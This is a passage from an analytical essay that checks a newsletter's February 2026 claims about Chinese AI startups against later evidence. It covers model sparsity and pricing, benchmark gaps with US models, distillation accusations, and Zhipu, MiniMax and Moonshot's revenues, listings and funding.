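Peng ends with three lessons from the February models. He argues that sparsity is now the default and gives Chinese models a lasting price advantage, that the best open-weight models now train on images and text together, and that their agents can do real work.

Later models are sparser, but not always cheaper. MiniMax's M4, released on 3 December 2026, has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them (2.4%) per token. That is a smaller share than in M2 but nearly seven times as many parameters per token, so each token takes far more computation. M4 costs $3.10 per million output tokens outside China, according to 刘 (2026), in *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, compared with $1.20 for the standard version of M2.5. Moonshot went further upmarket with Kimi K3 in July. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which also examines K3, concludes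 that Moonshot did not price it as a discount substitute for American models. Sparsity has let these companies build much bigger models at a tolerable cost, and they have used some of the savings to improve quality.

Peng is right about the trend on images but wrong that K2.5 learned vision and language "jointly from day one". Moonshot started with a nearly finished version of K2, already trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and trained it on about 15 trillion more of text and images. The mistake is easy to make because Moonshot describes K2.5 as "native multimodal". A separate experiment in Moonshot's report supports Peng's broader argument. With the same amount of data, a model trained on images from the start scored 43.8 on visual reasoning, against 39.0 for one trained on them only in the last fifth of training.

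MiniMax soon followed with M3, which it describes as natively multimodal and which also has its own form of sparse attention. Zhipu took longer, adding image understanding with GLM-5.4 in November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

Peng wrote in February that the new models were "credibly competing" with the best closed ones as agents. This was fair, although they were still behind. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional office tasks, Moonshot itself reported a score of 41 for K2.5, compared with 45 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for GPT-5.2.

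### Are Chinese labs within three months?

Peng writes in his post's subtitle that Chinese labs "stay within three months of top U.S. models". He doesn't explain the figure, but it probably comes from comparing release dates. Zhipu judged GLM-5 comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November. Three months was optimistic even in February, because by Zhipu's own account GLM-5 still trailed Opus 4.5 on longer tasks, such as running a simulated vending machine business for a year, and Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 by the time M2.5 came out.

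The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer gap when it tested DeepSeek V4 in April. It placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. V4 was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2 came closer in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* that it was the first Chinese model to reach the global top three on a major benchmark. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it through 70 narrow tests of cybersecurity skills, and the closed model with the most similar results was Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. The institute estimated that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through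 most of 2025, and by somewhat longer on extended tasks. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports these results in the newsletter *Import AI 465*.

Kimi K3, released on 16 July, is the strongest evidence for Peng's figure. The evaluator Arena ranked it above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Another evaluator, Artificial Analysis, ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

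K3 did less well on harder tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government institutes, puts it significantly below the newest frontier models at cybersecurity. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He thought K3's benchmark scores were better than its practical performance, partly because Moonshot ran the benchmarks at maximum effort. He pointed out that a gap of a few months matters more when progress is faster.

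These results suggest that the best Chinese models are roughly three months behind on popular coding and office benchmarks, but four to eight months behind in overall ability.

Moonshot narrowed the gap on agent work again in October with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its overall index, up from 44 for K3, and ranked it fourth, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (The index has evidently become harder since February, when GLM-5 scored 50.) On GDPval-AA, it gained 312 points and finished 20 behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. But it scored 52% to Opus's 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, and 25% to Opus's 32% on a physics test. In Moonshot's own results for scientific computing, it scored 38.1 against Astra's 68.1. Franzen (2026) concluded in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3.1 Pro had improved more at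 carrying out tasks than at general reasoning.

The available claims about the newest models come from the companies. Zhipu presents GLM-5.4 as equal to models with two to three trillion parameters, according to the Chinese news report *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗, 2026). The model passes each token through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it does more calculation without needing more memory. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that Zhipu also plans a model of about three trillion parameters, GLM-5.5, for December. MiniMax more modestly says that M4 matches the best Chinese and open models on most tasks. This claim does not extend to the best American models.

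### The accusation of copying

In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. This technique, called distillation, is common and uncontroversial when a company uses its own models. Zhipu, for example, finished GLM-5's training by having it learn from earlier versions of itself. If Moonshot and MiniMax did distill Claude, they avoided some of the work of figuring out how to produce good answers, and their models' scores are weaker evidence of what the two companies could achieve alone.

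In his post, Peng attributes the February models' progress to their design and training and doesn't discuss copying. Moonshot says in its K2.5 report that its own models produced the example answers used in fine-tuning, alongside work by human annotators. That is Moonshot's account of itself, and the accusation comes from a company that was losing business to cheaper Chinese models, so neither is enough to establish whether copying took place.

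Later tests provide only indirect evidence of distillation. Zvi described K3 as "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raised distillation as a possible reason for K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. A model trained on another model's answers would do best on the kinds of work those answers covered and could fall behind elsewhere. K3's uneven results fit that pattern, but Moonshot could have gotten similar results by concentrating on coding and office work.

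## Revenue, stock market listings and the question of survival

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax the next day, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu raised HK$4.35 billion (about $558 million) and MiniMax HK$4.8 billion ($620 million). Each had been losing roughly ten dollars for every dollar of revenue, and analysts thought neither was likely to make a profit soon, according to eNCA's *Startups go public in litmus test for Chinese AI*.

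A newsletter post about the listings is titled "Zhipu AI and MiniMax Just Went Public, But They're Not China's OpenAI". Peng probably wrote it, because the headline starts with the same pair-of-eyes emoji as many of his, but this is unconfirmed. *The Month China Closed the AI Stack* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) links to the post without naming its author. The comparison with OpenAI could refer to the companies' size, how they make money or their standing within China.

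### What the two companies sold in 2025

Zhipu sold mainly to institutions. In the first half of 2025, 84.8% of its revenue came from on-premise deployment, or installing a model on the customer's own machines. The buyers were mostly state-owned companies, banks and government agencies that could not send their data to an outside cloud, according to China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026), which draws on both companies' prospectuses. Telecom companies and other public-sector clients accounted for 43% of on-premise revenue in the first nine months of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Zhipu also had private customers, including the dairy company Mengniu, which used its model in an app that answers questions about healthy eating.

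Zhipu's on-premise work had a gross margin of 59.1%, which was high partly because customers supplied the computers. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, before research and other overheads. Because of the price war, Zhipu's API sales had a margin of −0.4%, which left nothing to put towards research. Research cost about 1.6 billion yuan in six months, more than eight times total revenue, and computing power made up 72% of that spending.

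MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $53.4 million, of which 71% came from consumer apps and 73.1% from overseas markets. The companion app Talkie brought in 35% and the video generator Hailuo 33%. Selling abroad protected MiniMax from price cuts in China, but it also led Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. to sue the company in September for $75 million over videos made with Hailuo.

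The companion apps Talkie and Xingye together had 20 million monthly users but earned little. ChinaTalk found that the average customer spent only $5 in nine months. MiniMax's gross margin was 23.3% overall and 69.4% on API and enterprise services, which implies only 4 or 5% on the consumer apps. Both companies therefore earned most of their gross profit from business customers.

Zhipu's 2025 revenue rose 132% to 724 million yuan ($105 million), but the company lost 4.7 billion yuan ($680 million), Fortune (2026) reported in April. By then, Zhipu's shares had still risen more than 570% and MiniMax's more than 470% from their offer prices.

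### The switch to API sales in 2026

Both companies changed their main source of revenue within a year.

| | Zhipu, first half 2025 | Zhipu, first half 2026 | MiniMax, first half 2025 | MiniMax, first half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan | $30.4 million | $116.6 million |
| Share from API sales (for MiniMax, all enterprise services) | 15.2% | 86.5% | 30.3% | 63.4% |
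| Gross margin | 50.0% | 26.4% | 12.1% | 17.9% |
| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan | About $400 million | $358 million |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | $138.7 million | $293.0 million |

Most of the 2026 figures come from *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, and the margins come from Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026). Asia Tech Review reports Zhipu's revenue as about $136 million, while Mo and Baptista's *Zhipu AI first-half revenue grows 400%* (2026) reports $142 million. The figures differ only because of the exchange rate.

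The growth rate of 400% is a little flattering, because Zhipu earned much less in the first half of 2025 than in the second. Compared with the second half, revenue grew by about 79%. The shift toward API sales is more impressive. Before the listing, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, aimed for API sales to reach half of revenue, and they far exceeded that share. On-premise revenue fell by about a fifth.

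Zhipu's gross margin almost halved, but the margin on its API business improved. If on-premise work still had a margin of around 59%, the API margin rose from slightly below zero to about 21%. Zhipu's total gross profit of about 250 million yuan covered only an eighth of its research spending.

MiniMax's figures are less encouraging. Its revenue from enterprise services grew eightfold, to $73.9 million, but the margin on those services must have fallen far below the earlier 69.4%. If the consumer apps only broke even, a total margin of 17.9% would mean about 28% on enterprise services. China Innovation Watch had taken the 69.4% margin as a sign that MiniMax could run its models unusually cheaply. That advantage either disappeared as the business grew or never applied to the services that grew fastest.

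Zhipu's net loss shrank by 12.1%, but its adjusted loss grew by the same percentage. Adjusted losses leave out items such as staff share awards and changes in the accounting value of investors' shares, so they are a better guide to what the business itself costs. MiniMax's adjusted loss more than doubled.

Li Di, who founded the AI company Nextie, told 北京商报 that the two companies had fallen back on the economics of cloud computing. An app developer can serve its ten-millionth user for almost nothing, but every token a model produces uses chips and electricity. Another commentator, Wang Chao, said API revenue depends almost entirely on how good the model is, which makes the business easy to understand and fiercely competitive. Investors seem to agree. Zhipu's shares fell by almost 30% in a day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, according to Fortune (2026).

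More recent revenue figures are much higher. Zhipu's annualised revenue was $1.6 billion in August, according to Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026), and MiniMax's was $800 million, according to Caixin's *MiniMax上半年收入1.17亿美元超2025全年 8月ARR达8亿美元* (2026). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. On that basis, Zhipu earned about $133 million in one month, almost as much as in the whole first half. These are the companies' own figures, and revenue in later months could be lower.

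Zhipu also had some luck. On 12 June a US export-control order took Anthropic's Fable models offline, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, when many developers were looking for a replacement. Fable came back on 1 July, but the August figure suggests that many of the new customers stayed with Zhipu.

### Raising prices

In February, less than two years after joining the price war, Zhipu raised the price of its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, by 30%. In Recode China AI, Peng connects the increase to agents' heavy use of tokens and their ability to take over part of an employee's work. He writes that Zhipu "seems to understand this" and notes that its shares rose by more than 40% in a single day.

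Peng is less confident about the Chinese market, where he says the paths to commercialization "remain unclear" and most consumer chatbots are still free. He calls the early commercial signs abroad "modest but real" and cites Moonshot, whose overseas API revenue had quadrupled since November 2025.

Results since then support Peng's view of agents. Tech Buzz China reports that Zhipu raised its API prices by about 83% and still handled 400% more API calls in the first quarter. Zhipu's API and open platform had annualised revenue of about $250 million by the end of March, and the company raised international prices again in April. Peng's word "modest" was accurate in February but soon looked too cautious. His view of the Chinese market has held up better, since the growth came largely from developers and businesses, and little from consumer chatbots.

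Zhipu's pricing power is limited, though, because GLM-5.2 is open-weight and DeepSeek charges about a fifth as much for V4. By August Zhipu was introducing cheaper products of its own, as Mo and Baptista reported. Moonshot has already had to lower its price, and charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3 in July. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.1 Sol. A Chinese startup can now charge as much as an American company for its best model, but would struggle to charge more.

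### Moonshot's route to a listing

Moonshot stayed private for longer and raised money quickly. Peng wrote in February that it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $10 billion. After Moonshot's $2 billion round in May, its financial adviser said annualised revenue had passed $200 million, according to Fortune. Dina (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* that in June the company wanted another $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion, about seven times its valuation six months earlier.

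In July, Moonshot told investors that it could list in Hong Kong within six months, according to Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026). Its annualised revenue had reached $300 million in June. After K3 came out, Moonshot reportedly opened a final private round at a $50 billion valuation (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly opens pre-IPO round at $50 billion valuation*, 2026). It then reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September (TechNode, *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing*, 2026).

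At a $50 billion valuation, investors in Moonshot would be paying about 167 times its annualised revenue in June. The multiple was probably lower by August, because K3 had brought in new demand. Zhipu's shares cost HK$1,230 on 1 September, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). That is more than ten times the offer price. If the number of shares has changed little, it values Zhipu at roughly $70 billion, or about 44 times annualised revenue. Investors paying Moonshot's price would therefore be betting that it will grow much faster than Zhipu, or that buyers will keep paying for the possibility of such growth.

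According to Tech Buzz China, Moonshot also plans to serve business customers differently, leaving installation and support to partners so that it can avoid building the large service team that on-premise work requires. This should keep costs down, but it makes the company depend even more on the quality of its next model.

### Is either company China's OpenAI?

The January headline was plainly right if it was about size. Zhipu and MiniMax were together worth about $23 billion after listing, less than 5% of OpenAI's reported $500 billion. Zhipu has since grown much larger, but its annualised revenue of $1.6 billion is still small next to OpenAI's.

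It has held up less well as a description of how the companies make money. In January one company mostly installed models for state-owned firms and the other mostly sold AI companions and video tools. By the summer both earned most of their revenue from developers and businesses that pay to use their models, many of them abroad. Coinbase's chief executive said the American cryptocurrency exchange was using GLM-5.2 and Kimi in production and had cut its AI spending by nearly half. Zhipu is perhaps closer to Anthropic than to OpenAI because its coding subscription is so important to its business, and in June Caixin asked in a headline whether Zhipu's valuation as a "Chinese Anthropic" was justified.

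Neither company leads the Chinese market as OpenAI once led the American one, and the 2026 results have not changed that. Zhipu was the second-largest Chinese provider of large language models in 2024, but its share was only 6.6%, according to its prospectus. Wang told 北京商报 that neither company's revenue is among the highest in the industry.

### Who can afford to continue?

Three of the four models Peng features in his February post come from Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax, which suggests that he considers these three companies the strongest of the six. But he does not rank the startups by their chances of survival, and a newsletter about new models will naturally favour companies that release them, so his selection shouldn't be read as a forecast.

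In March 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, predicted that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would dominate Chinese AI. He left out his own company and the other five startups. That makes the prediction more credible in one way, since it wasn't good publicity for 01.AI. But Lee had given up competing on general models, which gave him a reason to think that no other startup could do it either.

Lee was right that all three companies would remain powerful. In September, DeepSeek was preparing a Shanghai listing at a reported valuation of about $74 billion, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). A month later it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). (An AI agent drafts most of these weekly digests and Peng edits them,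 so they are better evidence of events than of his opinions.) But "dominate" was too strong, because Zhipu was worth about as much as DeepSeek in September and Moonshot's K3 was one of the best models in the world when it came out.

Lee's forecast could still come true if the startups run out of money. At the rate of their adjusted losses in the first half of 2026, Zhipu's listing proceeds would last about eleven months and MiniMax's about thirteen. DeepSeek's new funding round would be more than twenty times what Zhipu raised in January, and Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for their models with money from their other businesses.

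Zhipu and MiniMax have therefore kept looking for new capital. Both are also preparing to list on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). The amount they can raise depends on their volatile share prices. MiniMax's shares stood at HK$314 in late August, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss* (2026), down about two-thirds since April and below their first-day closing price. Restrictions that stop early shareholders from selling will also end in January 2027. They cover about 40% of Zhipu's original shares and the core insiders' holdings at MiniMax. When some earlier restrictions ended in July, MiniMax's shares fell 18% in a day.

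### The six companies in late 2026

Zhipu is in the strongest position of the six. It has the highest reported revenue, its API business has begun to earn a gross profit, and its high share price makes it easier to raise more money. Its main weakness is that customers can leave quickly when a rival releases a better model.

Moonshot arguably has the best models, but its finances are harder to judge because it has not published full accounts. A prospectus would show whether it makes money on API sales and how much it spends on computing power.

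MiniMax is growing quickly but looks more fragile. Huxiu calculated that Zhipu was worth 4.6 times as much with only 1.2 times the revenue, and attributed the difference to the quality of their models. But MiniMax also earns money from its consumer apps, whose revenue doubled to $42.6 million in the first half.

StepFun is the hardest company to assess. It kept building general models after DeepSeek's R1, but it publishes no accounts, and Asia Tech Review did not mention it among the Chinese AI companies linked with upcoming listings.

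Baichuan and 01.AI no longer compete to build the best general model. Baichuan could still support itself through medicine without matching Zhipu or Moonshot. 01.AI has no comparable specialty, and Lee's own forecast gave little reason to expect it to rejoin the leaders.
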